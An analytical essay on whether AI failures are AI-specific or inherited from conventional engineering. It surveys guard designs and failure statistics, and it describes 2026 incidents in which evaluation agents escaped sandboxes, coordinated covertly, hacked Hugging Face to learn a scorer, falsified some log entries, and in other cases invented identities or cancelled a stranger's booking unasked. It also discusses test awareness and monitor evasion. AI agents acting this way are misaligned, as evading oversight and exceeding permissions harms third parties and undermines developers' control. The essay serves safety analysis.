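Their main answer is to make the crude response rare. In a nuclear power station, the ordinary control system runs the plant, and a limitation system intervenes to keep it within a safe range without stopping it. The shutdown system acts only if those two are not enough. A car could have similar layers. Suppose its main AI classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The backup would treat the box as an unidentified obstacle and brake hard. A separate safety system that also treats the box as unidentified could change lanes earlier, so that the backup does not have to act.

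Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest several conventional backups, each for a narrow set of conditions, such as radar with emergency braking for dense traffic and longer-range cameras with speed control for motorways. An additional detector would have to recognise the current conditions and choose the right backup. They think this job may be simple enough to do without AI, but a mistake by the detector could disable the backup that is needed.

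### Where guards stop being enough

For systems that produce information instead of movement, developers often find it harder to define danger than to detect it. Some outputs are easy to check even if they were hard to produce. A conventional program can test whether a delivery schedule sends one lorry to two places at once, regardless of how the AI made the schedule. A language model can also translate requirements into a formal notation, and a verification tool can return them for correction until they pass. The method fails if the AI produces something the tool can't check. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an aircraft with different left and right sides, which an aerodynamic simulator might not be able to handle.

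Decisions about people are harder to check, but some tests are possible. A lender can rerun a loan application with only the gender changed and see whether the decision changes. This can reveal one kind of unfairness, but it can't show that the decision was right.

Open-ended text often has no specification. Bloomfield and Rushby summarise the usual standard as "I know it when I see it", which engineers can't program into a guard. For example, a request for an assistant to rewrite an essay looks the same whether the person is improving their English or hiding plagiarism, so a guard would need information about who is asking and why.

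Protections inside the model don't solve this problem. They rely on the same understanding of the situation as the rest of the model, so an error in that understanding is likely to affect both. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such protections can be useful but don't think anyone can assure their benefit. They expect external checks by a different AI to provide weak assurance at best, and the shared mistakes that Kim and colleagues measured support that expectation.

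The amount of AI in a system is a poor predictor of whether guarding will work. A guard can support a strong safety claim when engineers can say which states are unsafe, detect those states without relying on the model, and get the system to safety in time. Slow industrial processes and fenced vehicles can meet these conditions, and so can a delivery planner, although AI may do more of the work there than in a car. The self-driving car meets them for an obstacle straight ahead but only partly for other dangers, so guarding is already less effective near the "AI just does perception" end of the continuum.

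Guarding a system requires engineers to say which states are unsafe. For a general-purpose assistant, they can do this only for particular actions. A company can limit how much money an assistant may spend or which files it may delete, because ordinary software can block a payment or a deletion, but the company has no comparable way to block bad advice. Bloomfield and Rushby consider guarding infeasible for a hypothetical AI that matched people at every task.

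## The case that capable AI agents fall outside engineering experience

Engineers who put a guard around a trained component assume that the component is unreliable, but also that it won't search for a way past the guard. For example, low sun may blind a pedestrian detector and its guard at the same time, but the detector does nothing to bring that about. Some researchers argue that the second assumption fails for the newest AI agents. An agent is a model, usually a language model, that developers connect to tools such as a web browser and leave to work on a task with little supervision. If the researchers are right, agents carry an AI-specific risk for which engineers have no close precedent.

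### A component that searches for a way through

An agent pursues a goal in the sense that when something blocks one route to a result, it tries another. This does not imply that it has wishes or feelings. Developers train agents to do this by rewarding results, because an agent that gives up at the first error message is of little use. The case for a new kind of risk combines goal pursuit with two other properties. A capable agent may recognise that it is in a test, and it may act against the limits its developers set when those limits block the result.

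Capable AI agents fit poorly into the classification of causes. Engineers can try to estimate how often cars meet a triggering condition such as fading light, but an agent that tries one route after another creates its own triggering conditions. It will also tend to find conditions developers didn't anticipate, because they have usually closed off the others. The failure is also hard to name when an agent restates a rule correctly and then breaks it, since no part has failed and no requirement is missing. "Performance insufficiency" fits only loosely, because the agent was able to follow the rule.

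Test awareness weakens the evidence from tests. In the earlier illustration, an unsafe design passed one time in five, so a pass raised confidence that the design was safe from 50% to about 83%. Suppose an unsafe agent recognises the test three times in four and then behaves well. It passes 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 80% of the time, so a pass raises confidence from 50% to only about 56%. Repeating the tests adds little evidence if the agent recognises the same ones again.

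Evaluators have already seen models write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, warn that a capable agent might also detect monitoring and conceal its abilities. They suggest sending copies of the agent's actions to monitors through a one-way channel, so that the agent has nothing to detect or tamper with.

Independent barriers lose much of their value if an agent can keep its progress after getting through one. Suppose each of two barriers fails on one attempt in 10,000. If an agent had to defeat both in the same attempt, it would need 100 million attempts on average. An agent that gets through the first barrier and stays past it needs about 10,000 attempts for each, or 20,000 in total. Thousands of agents that share their discoveries could make that many attempts quickly.

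There are precedents for this outside safety engineering. Security engineers have long assumed an intelligent opponent, and banks protect themselves against dishonest employees who know the controls. But an AI developer may train the untrustworthy agent itself, run thousands of copies of it and give them all the same password, which a bank doesn't normally do with its employees.

### Whether AI safety is a branch of engineering

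The dispute over precedent also concerns who should work on the problem. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) proposes that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. The paper rejects two narrower definitions, one that limits the field to catastrophes from future systems and another, which it calls the Engineering Conception, that makes the field a branch of safety engineering.

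They take the Engineering Conception to mean that work counts as AI safety to the extent that it applies the distinctive methods of safety engineering, such as hazard identification and risk analysis. They read it this way because, if it meant only that both fields try to reduce harm, it would be the same as their own definition.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini first object that this definition excludes central parts of the field. They accept that much technical research qualifies. For example, work on manipulated inputs resembles work on component reliability, and the study of badly chosen rewards resembles hazard analysis. But some researchers ask whether an intelligent agent would have instrumental reasons to harm people, meaning that harming them would help it achieve some other goal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't think engineering methods are the best way to answer that question. The definition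 would also exclude philosophical work on what alignment means and proposals to license models according to the computing power used in training.

The second objection is that if funders and governments listened only to engineers, they would pass over other useful research without considering its merits. A company could also profess a commitment to safety while ignoring that research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini are especially worried about harms from autonomous agents, for which they claim "no analogue exists in traditional safety engineering".

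This argument is convincing about the boundaries of a field, but it doesn't show that engineering methods fail when the system is an agent. Harding and Kirk-Giannini state that capable agents have no analogue in engineering experience, but they don't argue for it. They also distinguish the Engineering Conception from the weaker view that AI developers should apply the lessons of safety engineering, which is all that Nolte and colleagues need. Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't claim that agents deserve priority. They suspect that work on catastrophic harms has no more merit than other ways of reducing harm, and they want researchers on bias and privacy in the same field as researchers on dangerous agents.

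Bloomfield and Rushby come close to the opposite position. They call aligning opaque models intractable and would rather engineer the system around them. In their view, everything a language model produces is a "hallucination", because a model that didn't hallucinate would only be searching its training data. Further training suppresses the harmful and useless hallucinations imperfectly, because there are huge numbers of defects, each of them rare.

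They also consider existential threats, such as an AI takeover of society, remote because they think current technology is far from real intelligence. They argue that even a small probability of such a threat would call for massive assurance, yet regulators focus on "trivial tests" and protections inside the models. They would rather policymakers focused on systems only slightly more powerful than those of 2025, acting together with people. They published this in October 2025, and within a year several AI developers had incidents that bear on both positions.

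### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two models, an unreleased research model and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated computing environments), and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes how agents got past the isolation and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

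OpenAI invited three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although they were supposed to work alone. About 700 of them joined the attack.

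Much of OpenAI's explanation would be familiar to an investigator of industrial accidents. The agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they could use a shared internal service that supplied software packages, and flaws in that service let them reach the internet. Many agents used the same credentials for the service, so they could leave messages for one another without breaking into anything.

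OpenAI also had warnings:

- In late May, an internal team noticed messages between agents and some forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to the cyber evaluation and advised that the run didn't have to stop.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the shared service. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it.
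- OpenAI removed the shared credentials from new work, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. By the evening of 8 July the agents had a new message board.

The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what the messages meant. Kroll and colleagues found the same pattern in other disasters, where people inside the organisation already knew of the hazard. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

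The test itself contributed, because its 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

The rest of the explanation is the agents' conduct. Their instructions allowed only one way of completing each task, according to Wijk and colleagues, so the intrusion didn't result from a missing rule. In their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, the agents described the attack as outside the task and unethical. Even so, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in.

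OpenAI reports that the agents were cheating by looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked. Many agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers by a shortcut, and they expected the scorer to read their records and disqualify them. The scorer made no such check, so the agents' awareness of being tested caused trouble even though they misunderstood the test.

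OpenAI traces this conduct to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward. Such cheating and attempts to get into systems outside the task both became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Agents also learned to communicate through improvised channels, and the more serious cases increased sharply during one run.

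The origin of this behaviour fits Khlaaf's view that AI fails systematically, because developers rewarded the wrong thing and the problem will recur until they change the training. The behaviour itself is AI-specific under the substitution test. A conventional program that can't find a file it needs normally reports an error and stops. It would break into another company's computers only if somebody had programmed it to.

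### How far the evidence goes

OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's news article *OpenAI*. Its evidence that alignment failed has had less outside scrutiny. The independent review did not cover the earlier events in training, the effectiveness of the safeguards or the planned repairs, so the account of how the behaviour arose is OpenAI's own.

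The two reports also seem to conflict on whether the agents altered records. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained falsified entries, all of them small experiments as far as they could tell. Both statements can be true if the researchers' transcripts differed from the logs the monitors read.

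The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although agents using that model had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its work and thought it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. They didn't catch it lying but couldn't rule that out. Common-cause problems like this arise when one language model checks another.

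In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in its products. The learned parameters were presumably the same, so the behavior that investigators attribute to a model depends partly on the system around it. A test of the model alone may therefore be a poor guide to how the product behaves, and vice versa.

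### Other intrusions in 2026

In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. Lu and Bengio describe the Anthropic incidents and two others, one of which happened in everyday use.

| Incident | Weakness around the model | Conduct of the model |
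|---|---|---|
| Agents using Anthropic's Claude models broke into three real organisations during cyber evaluations | A configuration error left the test machines connected to the internet, although the agents' instructions described an isolated simulation | One older model continued after its reasoning had identified the target as probably real; in another incident, a newer model stopped at that point |
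| An agent in an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute tried to insert harmful code into an unrelated public software project | The testers deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the supplier's cyber safeguards | The agent invented identities and kept pressing the project's maintainer to accept the code after its harmfulness had come to light |
| A personal assistant cancelled a stranger's place on the waiting list for a gym class | The booking system didn't check who was allowed to cancel a reservation | The user had asked only whether the assistant could move him up the list |

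Faulty configuration explains most of the Anthropic incidents. An agent told that a break-in is simulated is doing its task when it breaks into a computer, and a conventional scanning program with the same faulty connection could also have attacked a real system. Configuration does not fully explain the older model's conduct, because its reasoning had already identified the mistake. The newer model stopped, which is encouraging, but two incidents are too few to establish a trend.

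In the British case, the testers had chosen to allow internet access, so isolation didn't fail. They could have restricted what the agent was able to do with that access. No configuration error explains the invented identities, which makes this the clearest of the three cases of a risk that comes from the model. The gym booking required both a software defect and the model's behavior. The missing check was an ordinary defect that any dishonest customer could have exploited, and the assistant exploited it without being asked.

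Lu and Bengio sort the causes of all these incidents into ten failure modes, with two in the model, five in the surrounding system and three in both. The count doesn't measure how much each failure mode contributed, since one reward scheme may matter more than several weak passwords.

### The two positions after these incidents

The incidents count against the claim that harms from agents have no engineering analogue. The intrusion at Hugging Face looked much like an attack by a well-organised group of human hackers. OpenAI writes that such agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and it still recommends limited privileges, separation between systems and strong authentication. The source of the attack, however, lacks a good analogue, because the attacker came out of the company's own training process and already held some of its credentials.

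Bloomfield and Rushby were right that a safety argument can't rely only on protections inside a model. The hundredfold reduction shows that developers can change a model's behaviour a great deal, so "intractable" sounds too strong if it means that nothing works. But if the same reduction had applied to the 700 attackers, seven would have remained, and one could have been enough to post a discovery for the others. Their pessimism therefore still seems justified for strong safety claims.

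OpenAI had applied their preferred remedy by separating the agents from the internet, but the agents defeated it by attacking a service it depended on. Engineers have to design barriers around an agent to withstand a persistent attacker, which takes more than the checks they would use for a weak detector.

Bloomfield and Rushby expected the urgent, near-term danger to come from AI systems acting together with humans, but no human directed the agents at Hugging Face. This doesn't make an existential threat likely, since the agents were trying to get a passing score and OpenAI shut them down once it had recognised the problem. But Bloomfield and Rushby's inference that the threat is remote because current AI lacks real intelligence now looks weaker. Even if the agents lacked real intelligence, they could organise an attack lasting several days against a company's production systems.

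Lu and Bengio propose using a model without goals as one safeguard. In the Scientist AI approach, which Bengio leads, a predictor estimates the likely consequences of an agent's proposed action, and separate rules decide whether the action may go ahead. Developers would train the predictor for accuracy and never reward it for the effects of its predictions. If this worked, the predictor would have no incentive to help the agent it checks. But it would still be a trained component, and the safety argument would need evidence that it is accurate in situations nobody has tested.

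### Engineering practice or engineering vocabulary

OpenAI's response includes measures that a conventional safety engineer would recognise. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI is moving high-risk agents into stronger sandboxes, with separate layers of network isolation at the sandbox and around the whole group of computers. It is also extending automated monitoring of the agents' chain of thought to training and evaluation.

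The most important change may be that OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about it is false. On 27 June, the staff on call had found that real agent activity had caused an alert, and they let the run continue. The new rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, much as Nolte and colleagues want engineers to ground a fleet until they have dealt with a serious problem.

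OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitoring with knowledge of this incident, so it would be surprising if the monitors missed it. The result doesn't show how well the monitors would detect a different kind of misconduct, or agents that revealed less in their reasoning.

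OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* borrows more loosely, describing its approach to risk as "informed by" standards including ISO 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI. A company can be informed by a standard without meeting it, so the claim gives an auditor nothing definite to check. Audits of how AI companies organise their safety work are still uncommon. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR called for these investigations after the attack. METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct and whether the developer's repairs address the cause. These would be normal questions in an aviation investigation, but the August review didn't cover them.

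Safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, are at a similarly early stage. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate about them "nascent". It defines a safety case in terms of whether a system is acceptably safe to deploy. A developer who applied this definition literally might never have written a safety case for the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not intend to release it.

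A safety case for the evaluation would have had to claim at least that the agents couldn't reach the internet, that monitors would notice if they did, and that somebody would then stop the run. By the end of May there was evidence against the first claim, and nobody had acted on it. By 27 June there was also doubt that anyone would stop the run. A safety case would have given a reviewer grounds to stop the evaluation two weeks before the break-in, but only if OpenAI had made permission to continue depend on it.

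In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer calls for mandatory national safety regulation based on what models can do. Bloomfield and Rushby instead want regulation to target the deployed system and its application. This is the conventional approach, and it suits a car or a medical service. For the July incident, OpenAI's proposal has an advantage, because rules that apply only from deployment would not have covered a dangerous model still in the laboratory.

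## What failure records show about the two kinds of cause

Both the models and the systems around them contributed to the agent incidents of 2026, but a handful of incidents can't show which kind of cause is more common. That requires examining many failures and assigning a cause to each, which a few teams have done for AI-based systems. The share of failures they trace to machine learning ranges from none to almost two-thirds, and much of that spread comes from differences in how they counted.

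### Google's review of one pipeline

*How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020), an influential early study, examined outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines, drawing on almost 15 years of operating experience. Such a pipeline is a chain of programs that collects data, trains models on it and puts each new version into service. The study classified outages by whether the cause involved machine learning and whether it involved spreading the work over many computers. Most outages had more to do with spreading the work over many computers than with machine learning.

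Their abstract gives no counts, and two other sources give different figures. Stanford course notes titled *data distribution shifts and monitoring* (2022) report 96 outages, 60 of which had causes not directly related to machine learning, leaving 36 (37.5%) that did. In *Demystifying ML in Production*, McGlohon, another Google engineer, says that 30% of the outages in the same review were "inherent to ML" and 40% were "inherent to distributed systems".

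If both sets of figures describe the same 96 outages, the 30% that were "inherent to ML" come to about 29, seven fewer than the 36 that were "directly related to ML". The first category is probably narrower. A mistyped setting in a training program, for example, is related to machine learning, but learning from data doesn't make the typing mistake inevitable. This is a guess, because McGlohon's slides give neither a sample size nor a rule for deciding what counts as inherent. The 30% and the 40% don't have to add up to 100%, because Papasian and Underwood sorted the outages in two separate ways. An outage could belong to both groups, and at least 30% belonged to neither.

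On either set of figures, about a third of the outages involved machine learning. The rest happened because, for example, a scheduling program made a mistake or another program joined data from several sources incorrectly. O'Reilly's *Chapter 1. Introduction*, from a book on reliable machine learning that Underwood co-wrote, lists the most common failures of training pipelines, including missing data, software bugs, wrong configuration and too few computers. All of these failures also occur in data pipelines that don't train a model.

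The review covers only outages, though. A pipeline can deliver a new model on time every day while the model's predictions get steadily worse. The Stanford notes describe a retailer whose model predicted how much of each grocery item to order. It worked well at first, but within about a year it was ordering too much of some items and too little of others. The company eventually stopped using it, although no program had crashed. The notes also predict that the share of ordinary software failures will shrink as engineers get better tools for running machine learning. Google's figures are six years old, from before companies offered large language models as a mass service.

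### Incidents in generative AI services

Microsoft has published two newer studies of its own services. One, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), analysed serious incidents between June 2020 and February 2024. Two of the researchers labelled the incidents by hand and agreed almost perfectly. The team traced 27.2% of the incidents to infrastructure, such as worn-out chips, 24.5% to configuration, 21.5% to code bugs, 14.1% to customers' use of the service, and 12.7% to operator mistakes.

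These shares add up to 100%, but the study attributes no incidents to the model because it has no category for it. When Chen and colleagues sorted the same incidents by symptom, 14.5% involved invalid output, either low-quality responses (10.7%) or malfunctions of the filters that block harmful content (3.8%). Each of these incidents also had to be assigned to one of the five causes.

Engineers may have recorded some model failures under customers' use. Microsoft's engineers sometimes tell customers to change their prompts when "wrong usage" leads the model to return unexpected content. If a customer words a reasonable request clumsily and the model misunderstands it, an engineer could blame either the customer or the model, but the only category available was customers' use. Bad output can also have an ordinary cause. Chen and colleagues found that faulty graphics chips could make a service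 return gibberish.

The sample included only serious incidents with a detailed root cause analysis. This rule probably removed more model errors than password problems, because an expired password is easy to identify as a cause, while a model's poor answer may never be satisfactorily explained.

Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied a shorter period, from April to June 2025, and included all 156 incidents at the two severity levels they chose. About 60% began in the inference engine, the program that loads a model's parameters and uses them to answer requests, and about 20% began in infrastructure. The rest were either operational failures or "model configuration failures", a category that includes invalid parameters and invalid output. The model therefore accounts for at most about 20% of the incidents, and probably much less, because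 that category also includes plain configuration mistakes.

Failures in which the inference engine runs out of time or memory are hard to classify, but it is more useful to count them as inherited, since engineers deal with them as they would for any overloaded service, by sending traffic elsewhere or adding computers. The engine is conventional code, and about 40% of its failures were timeouts. But it runs out of time or memory partly because the model is enormous, and a small hand-written program doing the same job would need less of both, so some of these failures would be AI-specific if the substitution test were applied literally.

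When an incident had several causes, Ranganathan and colleagues classified it by the one mentioned first in the written summary. The same incident would go under the inference engine if the summary read "requests timed out after a machine failed," but under infrastructure if it read "a machine failed, so requests timed out." Agreement on labels was about 90% in a check of 31 incidents. This shows that the engineers applied the rule consistently, but not that the rule identifies the most important cause.

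*Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures* (Vardhan, 2026) attributes the claim in its title to "post-incident analyses across the industry", but gives no counts and doesn't identify a sample. Microsoft's figures are consistent with the claim for serious incidents in large online services, but are little evidence about cars or medical devices.

### Takeovers on Californian roads

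The best-known evidence in the other direction comes from automated cars. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every disengagement, meaning each time control passes from the software to the human test driver. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2018 study by Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, covers 5,328 disengagements from 12 manufacturers, whose cars drove about 1.1 million miles between September 2014 and November 2016.

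Banerjee and colleagues used a program that compared the wording of each report with a dictionary of phrases and assigned the best-matching cause. They attributed about 44% of disengagements to machine learning in perception, 20% to machine learning in planning and control, and 33.6% to the computing system, meaning hardware and ordinary software. The two machine-learning shares add up to 64%, the study's main result.

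But Banerjee and colleagues used a broad "machine learning" category. They put rain, sun glare and undetected construction zones under perception because the car has to interpret them from sensor data. They also included "design bugs", which they define as situations the car was not designed to handle. Many of these would be insufficiencies of specification under ISO 21448, and a car with hand-written rules would have them too. The manufacturers also had not disclosed how their cars worked, and a planner can consist largely of hand-written rules. The 64% is therefore closer to an upper limit on the trained components' share than to an estimate of it.

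Analysts can attribute the same accident to different causes. In one case, a Waymo test car had decided to yield to a pedestrian at a junction but hadn't stopped. The test driver took over and braked, and a car changing lanes behind the Waymo car hit it. The company's report could describe the cause as a reckless road user or as an incorrect prediction of behaviour. The other driver was legally at fault, but Banerjee and colleagues blamed the Waymo car's learned perception system for not interpreting the scene in time.

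The percentages also seem to come from a small part of the data. The study's breakdown by cause covers five companies, and the overall figures leave out Tesla because nearly all its reports were unclassifiable. The other four (Delphi, Nissan, Volkswagen and Waymo) reported 1,431 disengagements, about 27% of the total and fewer than Bosch, which the breakdown omits. Weighting each of the four companies' shares by its number of disengagements gives roughly 43% for perception, 22% for planning and control, and 33% for the computing system, very close to the published result.

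The computing system accounted for 83% of Volkswagen's disengagements but only 12% of Delphi's. This may be because Volkswagen's computers failed much more often, because its logs recorded frozen programs more reliably than misjudged pedestrians, or both.

Later researchers had the same difficulty. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) explains that they invented their own categories of cause because California prescribes none. In the studies it reviews, problems with the automated system, including perception, planning and decision-making, caused over half of the disengagements. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) relays a complaint that the reports are repetitive and often contain too little information to reconstruct what happened. The reports probably also miss many failures of individual sensors. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that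 a company may not report a failure if another part of the car compensated for it, or if nobody detected it and there was no crash.

Disengagements are usually harmless. Banerjee and colleagues counted one accident for every 127 disengagements. If test drivers catch perception mistakes easily but struggle when a computer freezes mid-turn, accidents could have a quite different mix of causes from disengagements.

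### Recalls of medical devices and robotaxis

Recalls and injury reports are closer to actual harm, but they contain less information about causes. *RecallRisk-BERT* (2026), a study of recall records at the US Food and Drug Administration, cites an analysis of recalls of AI-enabled medical devices between 1997 and 2024, in which flaws in software design accounted for a substantial share. That category could include a programming mistake, a missing requirement or a badly trained model, so the finding doesn't separate the two kinds of risk.

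*Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) counted over 1,460 adverse events between 2015 and 2024 for devices that use machine learning. About 92% were malfunctions and 7.8% were injuries. An event counts even if the model played no part in it, and these devices also have batteries, sensors and radio links that can fail. In one report, an AI algorithm in a heart monitor rejected an episode of irregular heartbeat as false. The report's problem code was "Program or Algorithm Execution Problem", which would also fit a bug in conventional software.

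Robotaxi recalls in the United States have similar limits. Companies file them with the road safety regulator when they correct a safety defect, even if the correction is only a software update:

- In February 2024 Waymo recalled 444 vehicles after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck, which a tow truck was pulling at an unusual angle. The software had mispredicted how the truck would move.
- In June 2024 it recalled 672 vehicles after one drove into a telephone pole. The software had given the pole a low damage score, and the map lacked a hard edge between the road and the pole.
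- In December 2025 it recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because some had driven past stopped school buses.

The missing edge on the map is a cause inherited from conventional engineering. The wrong prediction may well have come from a trained component, but an engineer could have set the damage score by hand. A recall filing that lists new software as the fix may not specify whether the company rewrote a rule or retrained a network. Every car running the same software has the same defect, so the number of vehicles recalled doesn't show how important the cause was. Waymo's recalls covered more vehicles over time mainly because its fleet grew.

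### The Uber crash in Tempe

Investigations of single events give the detail that these counts lack. The National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report on the Uber crash in Tempe is especially useful because it describes what the car's software did second by second.

Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h when it detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. It had about 110 metres to stop and would have needed about 30 under hard braking. The software never identified her as a pedestrian. The table separates the causes the Board described and classifies each by the substitution test.

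| What contributed to the crash | Kind of cause |
|---|---|
| The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicycle, and kept changing between classes | AI-specific, if a trained component did the classifying |
| Whenever the class changed, the software ignored her earlier movements when predicting her path | Inherited: a design decision |
| The software did not consider that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk | Inherited: an insufficiency of specification |
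| Once the software recognised an emergency, it held back hard braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms | Mixed: a design decision that made up for unreliable perception |
| Uber had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car | Inherited: integration |
| The test driver was looking at her phone | Inherited: operation |
| Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one and did too little to keep the remaining driver attentive | Inherited: organisation |

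Only the unstable classification is clearly a matter of machine learning. But as with the invented figures for the supervised car, we can't assign each cause a share of the crash. If the classifier had recognised a pedestrian and kept to that answer, the car would have had a record of her movement and several seconds to use it. An attentive driver would probably have saved her too. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own emergency braking switched on, and the car avoided her in 17 of 20 variations. Emergency braking isn't a purely conventional remedy, though, because it may use trained components to recognise people.

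Each counting rule would simplify this crash differently. Banerjee and colleagues' dictionary would presumably classify it as a machine learning failure, because the car failed to recognise its surroundings. A researcher who recorded only the Board's probable cause, the driver's inattention, would classify it as human error.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

The San Francisco accident that Bloomfield and Rushby cite happened on 2 October 2023, when a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

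Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. They reported in January 2024 that the car's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to clear the road after a minor side impact, which is sensible if it has collided with another car. A camera still showed the woman's legs, but the software had lost track of her.

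Losing track of the woman is probably an AI-specific cause. Mistaking the place of impact may be one too, although public accounts do not make clear how much of the collision detection was learned. The decision to pull over was a conventional engineering cause, because engineers had specified that response without requiring the car to check that nobody was underneath. Requiring that check could have prevented the dragging even with the same perception errors. Cruise's recall of 950 vehicles the following month changed how the cars responded after a collision.

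Much of the report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel covers the aftermath of the crash. Cruise's staff met regulators the next day without clearly telling them that the car had dragged the woman. The firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash. Poor disclosure contributed to the suspension but not to the woman's injuries, so the list of causes depends on which of the two an analyst is explaining.

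### Anthropic's infrastructure bugs

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining that the answers had got worse. Many suspected that the company had changed the models. Anthropic's postmortem, published in September, blamed three overlapping bugs in the infrastructure that ran them:

- A routing mistake sent some requests to servers that engineers had configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4, at first. After a routine change in how the company balanced traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour.
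- A misconfiguration on some servers occasionally made very unlikely words likely, so that English questions could produce answers with stray Thai or Chinese characters.
- A change to the code that selects the next word exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates the model's calculations into instructions for the chips. As a result, the system sometimes discarded the most probable word.

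In ISO/PAS 8800's terms, all three look like systematic errors in an AI system rather than output insufficiencies of a trained model, and retraining would not have fixed any of them. However, someone counting user complaints would have recorded hundreds of cases of a model giving bad answers.

The trained component made the bugs harder to find. Anthropic's tests missed the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A conventional program that skipped the step it should have taken next would probably have failed in an obvious way. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the errors occurred. The cause was inherited, but it lasted for weeks partly for an AI-specific reason, and none of the studies has a category for that.

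Underwood (2021) wrote in *SRE for ML* that once a model is stable, a decline in its quality often comes from the systems around it, such as a stalled pipeline or a wrong setting. At the time, companies had not settled whether model developers or reliability engineers should investigate. The Stanford notes likewise warn that much of what looks like a change in the outside world on a monitoring screen is an internal error, such as a bug in a data pipeline.

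### How far the percentages can be compared

The four counts put the boundary around machine learning in different places, and they count different events.

| Study | What it counted | Share nearest to the trained component | Main effect of the counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papasian and Underwood | Outages in one Google pipeline | 30% or 37.5%, depending on who reports it | Leaves out models that run but perform badly |
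| Chen and colleagues | Serious incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services | 0% by cause, though 14.5% had invalid output | Has no category for the model |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | 156 serious incidents in Microsoft's language-model services | At most about 20% | Groups model errors with configuration mistakes |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Disengagements, apparently from four car companies | 64% | Includes weather, missing requirements and planners of unknown design |

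Errors that nobody notices also distort the service figures. In another talk, Underwood (2021) explained that model quality is so hard to monitor that the public often detects incidents first. Chen and colleagues found that people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other services. They said this was partly because many of the generative AI services were still in development or preview. About 74% of the incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied produced a general server error, which is much easier for monitoring software to detect than a wrong answer.

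If a service has 100 infrastructure failures and 100 equally serious model failures in a year, and engineers notice 90 of the infrastructure failures but only 20 of the model failures, the model will account for 18% of the recorded failures, although it caused half of the actual ones. Misattribution has the opposite effect, inflating the model's share, as the complaints about Claude show. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to correct the published shares.

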